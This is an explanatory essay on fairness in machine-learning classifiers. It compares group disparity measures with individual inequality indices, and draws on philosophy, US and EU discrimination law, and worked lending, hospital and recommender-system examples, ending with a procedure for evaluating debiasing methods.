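Debiasing can also help many people while making the worst treatment worse. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) changed only the protected attributes of a single record, such as race and sex, and counted how many 0.05-wide bands a neural network's scores for it fell into. On some networks trained on Adult, the count reached 20, which covers the whole scale from 0 to 1.

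Akash and colleagues then retrained the networks on the discriminatory cases they had found. For one network trained on bank marketing data, the number of cases that a search could find fell from 1,608 to 264, but the highest count rose from 6 to 9. A rule that blocked the original network's output in the most sensitive cases lowered both figures, to 520 and 5. The retraining targeted individual discrimination, not group gaps, and some of the altered records describe people who are unlikely to exist. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a method by the number of people it helps.

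### Can screening pass over the best-qualified people in a group?

Unfairness within a group can also arise without any debiasing. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, studied classifiers that shortlist candidates for a job or a course. Their classifiers are calibrated over the whole population, but that doesn't guarantee the right order within each group, as this hypothetical example shows:

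| Score | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 52 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 60 of 100 |

An employer who shortlists everyone with a score of 0.6 selects 20 people from group B, 8 of whom are qualified, and rejects 20 others from B, 12 of whom are qualified. Shortlisting the other 20 instead would leave B's selection rate unchanged, so demographic parity can't detect the mistake. Equal opportunity and the label-based inequality index can, because the swap would add four qualified people to the shortlist.

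Okati and colleagues propose a condition called within-group monotonicity. For any two scores *a* < *b* and any group *z*,

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=a, Z=z) \le P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=b, Z=z),$$

where *f*(*X*) is a candidate's score and *Y* = 1 means that the candidate is qualified. In other words, a higher score must never mean a lower chance of being qualified than other members of the same group have. Group B breaks this condition.

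The repair merges neighbouring scores until the condition holds, while keeping as many distinct scores as possible. In the example, everyone would get a score of 0.5. This stops the employer from preferring the less qualified members of B, but it also discards a useful distinction within A. Scoring each group separately would preserve that distinction, but would treat people differently because of their group.

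Okati and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by simulating screening with US census data on about 3.2 million people, using employment as a rough stand-in for being qualified. With 15 possible scores, more than 30 per cent of non-citizens had a lower score than some less qualified non-citizens, while the problem hardly affected people born in the United States. The share of the whole population at risk rose with the number of possible scores, from under 5 per cent with ten or fewer to more than 12 per cent with 40. Small groups have few people at each score, so some of these cases may be due to chance. The repair made shortlists only slightly longer.

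### Is it fair to leave the choice to chance?

If ten applicants have equally good claims to five loans, a lottery is a reasonable way to choose between them. The decisions are still unequal if the benefit is the loan itself, with an index of 0.5 at alpha = 2. If the benefit is the chance of a loan, the index is zero because everyone has the same 50% chance. A lottery can also satisfy the similarity condition, which a strict cut-off breaks whenever it separates two nearly identical people. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses randomised classifiers to pursue individual fairness and studies whether they can also achieve demographic parity.

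This defence works only if the people in the lottery have similar claims. Equalised odds post-processing selects at random from everyone in a group who received the same original decision, so an applicant with a 95 per cent chance of repaying is as likely to lose a loan as one with a 55 per cent chance. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) acknowledges a similar limitation, since its method may randomise anyone's decision, and suggests limiting the randomness to part of the population.

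A random seed is an even worse lottery, because the draw happens only once, when an engineer trains the model. Suppose five lenders each give Ann an even chance. If they draw separately, the chance that all five refuse her is about 3 per cent. If they all use the same trained model, it is 50 per cent, and applying again won't help. Averaging many models makes the decision independent of the seed, but five lenders who use the same average will all give Ann the same answer.

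Open lotteries also have a practical drawback, since the people involved often dislike them. Singh and Castillo, who note this, propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the equally good models assigns. This settles every disagreement between the models in the prisoner's favour, which is possible because giving one prisoner a low rating doesn't prevent another from getting one. A lender with only 20 loans to give can't do the same if 30 applicants each have approval from at least one model.

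## Should fairness be judged between groups or between individuals?

Between 1955 and 1972, the gap in mortality between social classes in England and Wales grew steadily, while the lifespans of individuals in Britain became more equal. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* attributes the first finding to a report by Black and colleagues and the second to Le Grand and Rabin. Le Grand and Rabin thought the findings contradicted each other, but both can be true, because lifespans become more alike when fewer people in every class die young, even if the class averages move apart. Whether health became fairer is then a moral question, and the same question arises when debiasing narrows a group gap but raises individual inequality.

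### The case for comparing individuals

In 1999 Murray, Gakidou and Frenk, then at the World Health Organization, proposed measuring health inequality across individuals without first sorting people by class, income or race.

1. Ill health matters equally whether the person who suffers it is rich or poor.
2. A comparison of group averages misses any inequality unrelated to the groups chosen.
3. Researchers cannot investigate the causes of an inequality they have not measured.
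4. So they should first measure inequality among individuals and then look for its causes, including social ones.

In *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000) agree that doctors should care equally about every patient. But they deny that this settles how governments should set priorities, because the same groups persistently have more illness and fewer resources for dealing with it.

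Braveman and colleagues also deny that the argument counts against studying groups, since researchers can compare groups and still study variation inside them. A researcher who knows only that some people are healthier than others doesn't know where to look for the cause, whereas a mortality gap between education levels suggests where to start. Murray and his co-authors had complained that choosing groups in advance prejudges the cause. Braveman and colleagues answer that a gap between education levels doesn't imply that education itself is the cause. They add that Murray and his co-authors had recommended comparing geographical areas, which are also groups chosen in advance.

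In a response printed with this criticism, Murray, Gakidou and Frenk say they never meant to replace research on social groups. They wanted a better measure of the health inequality to be explained, and expected the worse health of disadvantaged groups to be part of the explanation. The remaining dispute is over which measure governments should watch. Braveman and colleagues have the stronger case, because a government that watched only individual inequality could have missed the widening class gap after 1955. According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, WHO emphasised groups from 1995 to 1998, and its researchers emphasised individuals from 1998 to 2003. *Inequalities in health* reports that WHO now recommends breaking down health indicators by group.

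For classifiers, an evaluator can calculate both group disparity and individual inequality from the same decisions, so neither has to come first. This resolves part of the dispute, but not the disagreement about whose disadvantage deserves priority.

### Does proportional representation reduce inequality?

Walter Benn Michaels, an American literary theorist, attacked the focus on groups in a 2009 essay in the London Review of Books. He observed that the United States had become less racist and sexist since 1969, yet the top fifth's share of earnings had risen from 43 to 49.7 per cent. He argued that if every race had its proportionate share of places in each fifth, the gaps between the fifths would be the same and society would be "exactly as unequal".

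His argument applies to incomes the same reasoning as the example of the lender with 20 loans, whose index stays the same however it divides them between groups. Both hold only if the number of places and the value of each are fixed. But discrimination can also affect how much a job pays. Suppose a firm employs a man and a woman as cleaners and a man and a woman as managers. The men earn 20 and 60, and the women earn a quarter less, 15 and 45. Equal pay for the same job lowers the inequality index at alpha = 2 from 0.138 to 0.125. So ending discrimination can reduce total inequality, contrary to Michaels, although most of the inequality in this firm is between cleaners and managers.

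One reader of the essay, Mark Notturno, replied that few Americans have ever wanted to end economic inequality as such, and that many object only to the part that discrimination causes. For someone with that view, proportional representation achieves exactly what it should. *Show Him the Money*, The Nation's review of an earlier book by Michaels, argues that if universities abandoned diversity efforts, the result would be more privilege, not more equality.

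Michaels himself says that anti-racism is good. He is right to warn that equal representation can't substitute for a more equal distribution, but his argument is no reason to tolerate a gap between groups.

### Why compare groups?

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, defended group comparisons in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). She argued that comparing individuals gives little basis for calling an inequality unjust, because it doesn't reveal where the inequality came from. One person may be poorer than another through bad luck, choice or discrimination. A gap between groups that persists across many areas of life is evidence of a cause in social institutions, which people can change.

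Lifespan illustrates her point. *The contribution of educational inequalities to lifespan variation* reports that the ages at death of two European men from the same country differ by 7.5 to 10.5 years on average, depending on the country. Part of that difference comes from genes and chance. Few people would call that part unjust, and comparing education groups excludes most of it.

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of oppression as a birdcage, whose wires together trap the bird although no single wire could. For example, employers design good jobs for people with no children to look after, so many mothers take worse jobs, depend on a partner's income and risk poverty if they separate. Young adds that someone who has overcome such obstacles is not the equal of someone who faced fewer, even if both now have the same income. An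 inequality index of their incomes would be zero, so it would miss this difference.

Her argument doesn't apply to every grouping. In *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, Lyon (2022) imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M happen to be richer than people with surnames from N to Z. The poverty may be objectionable, but surnames don't cause it. Lyon argues that a gap between groups matters when group membership helps cause the disadvantage and people could change that cause. The between-group component would be the same for surnames as for race if the group sizes and means were the same, so an evaluator has to justify the choice of groups on other grounds.

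A common objection is that group membership is a poor guide to how well off someone is. Closing a gap in university admissions may mostly help the richest members of a poor group. Lyon replies that privileged people can still suffer as members of a group, like a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop. This example shows that the banker has a complaint about taxis, but not that his child should get a scarce university place ahead of a poor white applicant.

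The philosopher Nir Eyal makes a more fundamental objection in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology* (2018), arguing that group inequalities are useful to measure but not bad in themselves. If a gap matters as evidence of injustice, closing it doesn't necessarily remove the injustice. A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each group can equalise approval rates while schools, wages and housing stay as they were. In Young's terms, the lender has removed one wire of the cage. That may still be worth doing, because loans are valuable, but equal approval rates no longer show whether the other wires remain.

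Comparisons between groups and between individuals can both miss some injustices. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, describe a hiring market in which each firm offers a qualified candidate low wages because it expects other firms to do the same. The candidate then receives only low offers, although no firm dislikes them. Fish and Stark show that such outcomes can satisfy the usual criteria for groups and the similarity condition for individuals, because both allow a system to treat everyone equally badly. Their alternative, relational equality, concerns whether some people have power or status over others. They define only its most blatant violations, so an evaluator can't yet use it to measure the fairness of a lender's decisions.

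### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns attributes the apparent conflict to unstated assumptions. A university might admit fewer students from group A than from group B. If its staff believe that discrimination explains the difference in test scores, they have the same reason to require equal admission rates and to change their judgement of which applicants are similar. If adversity lowers the scores of applicants from A by an average of 100 points, an applicant from A with 1500 is similar to an applicant from B with 1600. Treating these two alike satisfies the similarity condition and narrows the gap in admission rates. If the staff instead believe that the difference in scores comes from free choices, they have no such reason to adjust the scores or require equal rates.

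Binns also denies that the similarity condition treats people as individuals. A decision-maker who follows it still generalises from recorded features, so two applicants with the same record get the same decision whatever else is true of them. Some legal philosophers hold that justice requires judging each case on its own facts, and no statistical measure can provide that.

His argument is about similarity, but it also applies to inequality indices that depend on labels. Suppose applicants count as deserving if they score at least 1550. Under the label-based rule, admitting the applicant from A with 1500 gives her a benefit of 2, because she is not considered deserving. After the correction, she counts as deserving, so admission gives her a benefit of 1. Admitting her can therefore raise the index under one assumption and lower it under the other.

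This reconciliation works to the extent that people agree on the size of the correction. It doesn't help when the benefit is the place itself, because beliefs about past discrimination don't change how many people have places.

### Equality of opportunity

The American economist John Roemer offered a more precise compromise in the 1990s. He divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, for which the person is not responsible, and effort, for which they are. People with the same circumstances form a type. Roemer considers differences between types unfair, but accepts differences within a type if they reflect effort.

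Effort is hard to compare across types, because circumstances affect that too. If the typical child of rich parents studies ten hours a week and the typical child of poor parents studies five, Roemer attributes the difference to their circumstances. He therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their own type, so the two typical children count as equally hard-working. Write $v_t(r,\varphi)$ for the outcome of someone in type *t* at rank *r*, where *r* runs from 0 to 1, under policy $\varphi$. Roemer's rule is to choose the policy that maximises

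$$\int_0^1 \min_t\, v_t(r,\varphi)\,dr.$$

The formula takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank, then averages those outcomes over the ranks. The table applies this to three people in each of two types, listed from least to most effort.

| Policy | Poor parents | Rich parents | Gap in means | Roemer's average | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.073 |
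| Equal means | 5, 20, 50 | 15, 25, 35 | 0 | 20 | 0.167 |
| Equal at each rank | 15, 25, 35 | 15, 25, 35 | 0 | 25 | 0.053 |

The second policy closes the group gap, but by Roemer's rule it is no better than doing nothing, because the least hard-working child of poor parents is now worse off. The third policy is the best of the three. It leaves some inequality (an index of 0.053), which Roemer would accept as the result of effort.

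That acceptance is the weak point, because anything an evaluator leaves off the list of circumstances counts as effort, including pure luck. If Ann gets a loan and Beth doesn't only because of a lender's random seed, Ann ranks higher within their type, although she did nothing to earn it. Binns notes that some philosophers also reject the line between luck and choice, since someone may freely give up a good career to help others and not deserve to end up poor. Roemer's rule therefore justifies ignoring inequality within groups only where someone has shown that it reflects effort, which none of the debiasing tests described earlier did.

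### Fair treatment can increase inequality

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separate the question of whether a system treats people of equal merit equally from the question of how it affects inequality in the population. Debates about algorithms often merge the two.

By "merit" they mean whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity. Write *M* for merit, *W* = 1 for a favourable decision and *A* for group membership. Their main example of a fairness criterion is predictive parity, which requires that the people selected have the same average merit in every group:

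$$E[M\mid W=1,A=a]=E[M\mid W=1].$$

Suppose merit, *M*, is either 0 or 1 and an employer can predict it perfectly. An employer who maximises profit hires exactly the people with *M* = 1, so the average merit of those hired is 1 in every group, which satisfies the criterion of equal average merit. If bad schools mean that 60 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have *M* = 1, the employer hires those percentages of each group and still meets the criterion. Kasy and Abebe conclude that using such criteria means judging fairness by the employer's aim.

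They evaluate effects on inequality by asking how much a statistic changes when one more person of a given kind gets the favourable decision. For the variance of income, this effect is approximately

$$(Y^1-\mu)^2-(Y^0-\mu)^2,$$

where $Y^1$ is the person's income with the job, $Y^0$ is their income without it and $\mu$ is the population mean. Take a job that adds 10 to a person's income and a population with a mean of 30. Hiring someone who has 10 changes the expression by 100 − 400, or −300. Hiring an equally productive person who has 40 changes it by 400 − 100, or +300. The employer's profit is the same either way. Always hiring the poorer applicant reduces inequality but doesn't give equal treatment for equal merit, and a fair lottery gives up some of that reduction.

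Kasy and Abebe make three criticisms of fairness criteria: they allow any inequality that merit justifies, they cover only the decision in question, and they leave out inequality within groups. An inequality index over a classifier's benefits addresses only the third, because the label-based rule also takes merit as given and the index omits what people have apart from the decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and doubts that the statistical properties of algorithms have more than a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

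Measuring effects on the whole population is a demanding alternative because an evaluator needs to know people's incomes and how the decision affects them. It also permits unequal treatment of equally qualified applicants, which many people consider unfair even in a good cause. Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose the system's objective, a question neither measure addresses.

### The levelling-down objection

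Suppose one person has 9 and another has 4. Reducing the first person to 4 removes the inequality but benefits nobody. If equality is valuable in itself, this change still makes the world better in one respect. Many people find that implausible and conclude that equality has no value of its own, an argument the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. The objection applies equally to individuals and groups, so it gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

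This has happened in practice. After courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public facilities, the city closed its swimming pools. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed this, partly because the closure affected Black and white residents alike.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so they can say that closing the pools was better in one respect but much worse overall. Another reply is that some wrongs lie in treating some people worse than others. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a response to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, notes that levelling either up or down can remedy a comparative injustice, but only levelling up can remedy a noncomparative one. If a school teaches physics only to boys, cancelling the course ends the unequal treatment. But if every child has a right to learn physics, cancelling it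 wrongs the boys as well.

This distinction matters for classifiers because many of their errors wrong people regardless of how others are treated. In the cancer screening example, a Black patient whose cancer the system missed has the same complaint even if the system starts missing more cancers in white patients.

Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One version adds up the square roots of what people have. Amounts of 9 and 4 give 3 + 2 = 5, and levelling down to 4 and 4 lowers the sum to 4. Dividing the original amount equally, so that each person has 6.5, raises the sum from 5 to about 5.1. The priority view therefore favours transfers to the poor, but a pure loss never counts as an improvement. The welfare measure that Heidari and colleagues used as a constraint on classifiers has the same form.

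One difficulty with the priority view is that "worse off" refers to people's lives, not to a single decision. A millionaire wrongly refused a loan has the lowest possible benefit under the label-based rule but isn't badly off. The priority view also has trouble explaining what is wrong with favouritism that leaves nobody worse off. Suppose a bank gives a free service only to white customers when it could easily give it to everyone. On the priority view, the gain to white customers is good, and the only thing wrong is the missed chance to help more people, not the unequal treatment itself. The priority view is therefore a good safeguard against levelling down but an incomplete account of discrimination.

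### What does the law compare?

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) links group fairness to disparate impact and individual unfairness to disparate treatment. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The match is rough because US courts use group statistics to protect individuals.

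In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. The test excluded a larger share of Black candidates than white ones, but the agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates:

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

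Four Black employees who had failed a promotion test sued under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The state argued that the final result, its "bottom line", favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four, holding that Title VII mainly concerns "the protection of the individual employee". An employer can't excuse a discriminatory obstacle for some members of a group by treating other members well. The dissenting judges objected that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the final result for the group should decide it.

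The individual right the majority recognized is not a right to low inequality. If the benefit is promotion, the inequality index depends only on how many candidates the agency promoted, so neither it nor the group gap in promotions could have revealed the problem with the test. Only the group gap at the testing stage could, so an employer who removes bias from the last step of a hiring system may still be liable for an earlier one.

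In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and later lost her post to a gay man. Some lower courts required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down this requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms. The Court didn't decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, and the case wasn't about disparate impact. But the ruling makes it easier for majority applicants in some parts of the country to challenge a debiasing method that led to their rejection. Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the simplest way of equalising selection rates.

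Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether equality law should look at groups. Owen Fiss argued that the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution should protect the status of disadvantaged groups, because equal treatment can leave their disadvantage in place or reinforce it. Young agrees with him in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, though she thinks he treats groups too much as natural kinds.

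The US government has turned against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to avoid using it as far as possible. That September, the agency that enforces Title VII moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The federal consumer finance regulator proposed in November to end disparate-impact liability for lenders, and in December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and none of these steps can repeal that law. States can also make their own rules. Illinois, for example, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

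European Union law still compares groups in its rules on indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one sex or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a measure of fairness. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

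EU law lets employers consider a candidate's group when trying to close a gap, as long as they can also consider the candidate as an individual. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's highest court rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose the man for reasons specific to him.

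### Hospital beds and vaccination reminders

Suppose a hospital has 20 intensive care beds for 100 patients, all equally likely to benefit. Half the patients belong to group A and half to group B, and an algorithm gives 14 beds to A and 6 to B.

A group comparison favours 10 beds for each group, especially if the algorithm has learned from a history of worse care for B. As with the lender's 20 loans, the inequality index is the same however the beds are divided, so someone who cares only about individual inequality has no reason to change this division. They could ask for more beds, or for a lottery if the benefit being measured is the chance of a bed. Roemer's rule gives the same result as the group comparison as long as illness is a matter of circumstance. But if smoking counts as effort, the rule could allow fewer beds for smokers.

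The priority view is based on how well people's lives have gone, so it might give B more than 10 beds. Nielsen and Albertsen argue in *Pandemic justice* (2023) that social inequality affects both people's risk of exposure to Covid-19 and how they respond to infection. They conclude that welfare states should give particular weight to protecting the socially disadvantaged. Kasy and Abebe's concern with inequality in the wider population supports a similar conclusion. However, some patients in A would lose a bed to patients with the same medical need, and they could complain of unequal treatment.

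Suppose the hospital also uses an algorithm to decide who gets a text message about vaccination. Messages cost almost nothing, so the hospital could send one to everybody.

| Who gets a reminder | Group gap | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of A, 60% of B | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| 60% of each group | 0 | 0.333 |
| 90% of each group | 0 | 0.056 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

The group gap is the same for the last three policies, although one of them only takes reminders away from A. The index and the priority view both rank that policy last and sending everyone a reminder first. Young and Roemer would not object to a universal service either, so the reminders don't produce the disagreement that the beds did.

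Sending everyone a reminder may still not protect everyone equally. If people in B live further from a clinic, fewer of them will act on the message. The index for reminders would be zero, and only a comparison of vaccination rates between the groups would reveal the problem. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) proposes a method for such cases that starts from a measured gap in outcomes and identifies where to intervene so that the disadvantaged group does better. For the hospital, that might mean opening a clinic nearer to where people in B live.

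## How should a debiasing method be evaluated?

An evaluator can calculate a group gap and an inequality index from the same list of decisions, so reporting both takes little extra work. But most evaluations of debiasing methods report only group gaps and accuracy, which are not enough to tell who gained and who lost.

### What do evaluations report now?

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that use any of 13 fairness toolkits. They found 204. Of these, 60 dealt with a real problem such as credit approval, and the rest were mostly tutorials and experiments. In 83 per cent of the 60, the programmers relied on basic quantities such as accuracy or the number of false positives, and in the other 17 per cent they used a ready-made group measure. None used a measure of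 individual or subgroup fairness. These projects are all public, and companies may evaluate their systems differently in private.

Researchers report several figures when they evaluate debiasing methods, but their fairness measures mostly compare groups. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses group gaps and four measures of predictive performance. In *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) tested a debiasing method for decision trees with four group measures and a "flip rate", the share of people whose decision changes when their recorded sex or race changes. The flip rate concerns individuals, but a classifier that ignores sex and race has a flip rate of zero no matter how unequally its errors are distributed. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) applies the Gini index to a list with one entry per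 group, so the result also measures group disparity.

One exception is *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, which reports generalised entropy at alpha = 2. Another is *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, in which Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) include the Theil index (alpha = 1) in FairPrep, a benchmark for methods that change the training data. They describe the index as rising sharply on the Adult census data at "more lenient" cut-offs, but do not state the benefit function. FairPrep is built on AIF360. Under that toolkit's label-based rule, the index would be about 0.03 if the classifier approved everyone and 0.27 if it refused everyone, so it probably rises at stricter cut-offs.

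The toolkits partly explain the pattern. AIF360 mainly offers error rates and their differences and ratios between two groups. It also calculates the overall inequality index and the between-group component, but lists no measure for the within-group component. The two components add up exactly to the overall index, so an evaluator can find the within-group component by subtraction if both figures use the same alpha and the groups include everyone. Another AIF360 function accepts any list of benefits, so the evaluator doesn't have to use the built-in rule. Fairlearn has no inequality index, but its MetricFrame tool reports any chosen measure for each group.

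### A procedure in seven steps

Each of these steps can separate methods that would otherwise look alike.

1. State the benefit function and why it suits the decision. Changing the value of a false positive from 2 to 1.5 can reverse a ranking, so readers can't interpret an index without knowing the rule. If the labels are doubtful, the evaluator can add a second index in which the benefit is the decision itself. At a fixed selection rate this second index is the same for every method, so only its split by group is informative.

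2. Compare methods at the same selection rate. Otherwise, one method may look fairer only because it approves more people. Oldfield and colleagues found an extreme case in the German Credit dataset, where learned fair representations relabelled all 1,000 applicants as good risks. The group gap in the labels vanished, and so did every difference between similar people. To make methods comparable, the evaluator can move each method's cut-offs until all approve the same number, then measure the gap again, because moving a cut-off can reopen it. If the number of approvals isn't limited, the unadjusted results belong in the report too, since approving more people may be a real benefit.

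3. Report each group's selection and error rates, before and after debiasing. True positive rates of 80 per cent in both groups and 40 per cent in both groups give the same gap, zero. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image and text classifiers in which debiasing harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

4. Report overall inequality and both components. The total shows whether outcomes became more equal, and the components show whether the change came from the group means or from differences inside the groups. Each group's own index is also useful because the weights in the within-group component can change even when inequality inside every group stays the same.

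5. Repeat the calculation for several values of alpha, such as 0.5, 1 and 2. A method that helps the people with the lowest benefits may rank well at a small alpha and badly at a large one. Under the label-based rule, starting at 0.5 avoids the infinite values that wrongful refusals cause at alpha = 0.

6. Repeat the training with different random seeds and give the uncertainty. Different seeds show how much the result depends on training, but not how much it depends on which people happened to be in the test set. For that, the evaluator can draw many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate everything on each. Both methods should use the same seeds and samples, so that the evaluator can put an interval around the difference between them.

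7. List whose decisions changed, by group and true label. The averages and the index miss swaps between similar people, such as Ann and Beth. Some decisions would change anyway if an engineer retrained the original classifier with a new seed, so the list needs that number for comparison.

### Three routes to the same gap

This table applies the procedure to three of the routes to parity worked out earlier. Each group has ten applicants, five of whom would repay. The lender starts with one wrongful refusal in group A and three in group B, plus one undeserved approval in each group.

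| Measure | Before | Correct two wrongful refusals in B | Correct one in B, add one in A | Add two in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rate | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection rate in A, B | 50%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 30%, 30% |
| True positive rate in A, B | 80%, 40% | 80%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% |
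| Overall inequality, alpha = 1 | 0.259 | 0.139 | 0.259 | 0.396 |
| Overall inequality, alpha = 2 | 0.179 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.281 |
| Between-group component, alpha = 2 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group component, alpha = 2 | 0.173 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.281 |
| People who gained a loan | – | 2 in B | 1 in B | None |
| People who lost a loan | – | None | 1 in A | 2 in A |

An evaluator who reported only the gaps would give all three routes the same perfect score, even though one gives loans to two deserving people and another takes loans away from two deserving people.

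Most evaluations include accuracy, which is 80, 70 and 60 per cent for these three routes. Accuracy doesn't distinguish all routes, however. The fourth route described earlier, adding two undeserved approvals in B, also achieves demographic parity, with the same 60 per cent accuracy as adding two wrongful refusals in A. But it gives loans to half of each group instead of 30 per cent, and its index at alpha = 2 is 0.200 instead of 0.281.

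The routes in the table also approve different numbers of people: ten, eight and six. A lender with money for only eight loans couldn't use the first route, and the third would leave the lender with money for two more loans.

### Does the best method depend on alpha?

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of alpha matters for recommender systems. They measured benefit as exposure. An item in place *r* of a user's list of 20 recommendations gets 1/log₂(*r* + 1) units of exposure, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third place and less further down. A provider's benefit is the average exposure of its items.

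Li and colleagues used three datasets: games on Steam, grouped by publisher; Amazon's video game category, grouped by brand; and beers on the review site BeerAdvocate, grouped by brewery. They ran two ordinary recommenders, LightGCN and SASRec, and eight debiasing methods on each dataset. Four of the methods work during training and four re-rank the finished lists. They tuned every method to keep about 90 per cent of the original recommender's accuracy on validation data, so that no method could look fairer just by giving up more accuracy. They averaged the results over five seeds.

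In some settings one method was best throughout. CPFair, for example, had the lowest index on Steam with LightGCN at all four values of alpha. In others the ranking reversed, as it did for two re-ranking methods on BeerAdvocate with SASRec:

| Alpha | FairRec | ElasticRank | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.893 | 1.222 | FairRec |
| 0.5 | 0.822 | 0.885 | FairRec |
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.894 | ElasticRank |
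| 2 | 1.952 | 1.561 | ElasticRank |

Values can be compared only within a row, because alpha changes the scale of the index. FairRec does better when the index is most sensitive to breweries that users hardly see, and ElasticRank does better when it is most sensitive to the breweries that dominate the lists. With LightGCN, the leading re-ranking method changed from FairRec to ElasticRank at alpha = 1 and then to PMMF at alpha = 2.

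A method can score better on a conventional measure while making things worse for the least visible providers. On the Amazon data with LightGCN, a method called FOCF lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894, but the index at alpha = 0 rose from 9.5 to 13.2.

Methods with similar total inequality could also differ in how much of it was within groups and how much was between them. On the same data, CPFair and PMMF had indices of 0.35 and 0.30 at alpha = 0. When Li and colleagues grouped brands by the number of items they sell, most of CPFair's remaining inequality was within groups, while PMMF's was split more evenly. The split also depended on how they defined the groups. On Steam, the between-group share was usually much larger when they grouped publishers by how often users interact with their games than by catalogue size.

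Their case study uses the two methods in the table. A platform worried about a few breweries taking most of the exposure would look at alpha = 2 and choose ElasticRank, while one worried about breweries with almost no exposure would choose FairRec, which the Gini coefficient also favours. At alpha = 2, most of the inequality left by ElasticRank was within groups under both groupings, so closing the remaining gaps between groups would remove less than half of it.

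The case study departs less from ordinary practice than it seems. ElasticRank also does better on Shannon entropy, another conventional measure. Li and colleagues point out that the index at alpha = 2 always ranks methods in the same order as two other established measures of concentration. The new choice came from deciding which providers mattered most and did not depend on the split by group.

Most reversals persisted after retraining. On Steam with SASRec, Li and colleagues examined 12 pairs of methods whose order differed between alpha = 0 and alpha = 2. Seven pairs reversed in all five runs, four in four of them, and one in only one. The FairRec and ElasticRank pair was among the seven, but they didn't repeat this test on BeerAdvocate.

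Results at alpha = 0 are the least reliable, because some providers get no exposure and the formula then needs a small substitute for zero. On Steam, FOCF ranked as more equal than PMMF with one substitute and less equal with a larger one. The reversal on BeerAdvocate doesn't depend on the choice of substitute, since FairRec also leads at alpha = 0.5. A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues merged 614 small breweries into a single provider, leaving 637 in the analysis. Any inequality among those 614, which may include many of the least visible, is missing from every figure.

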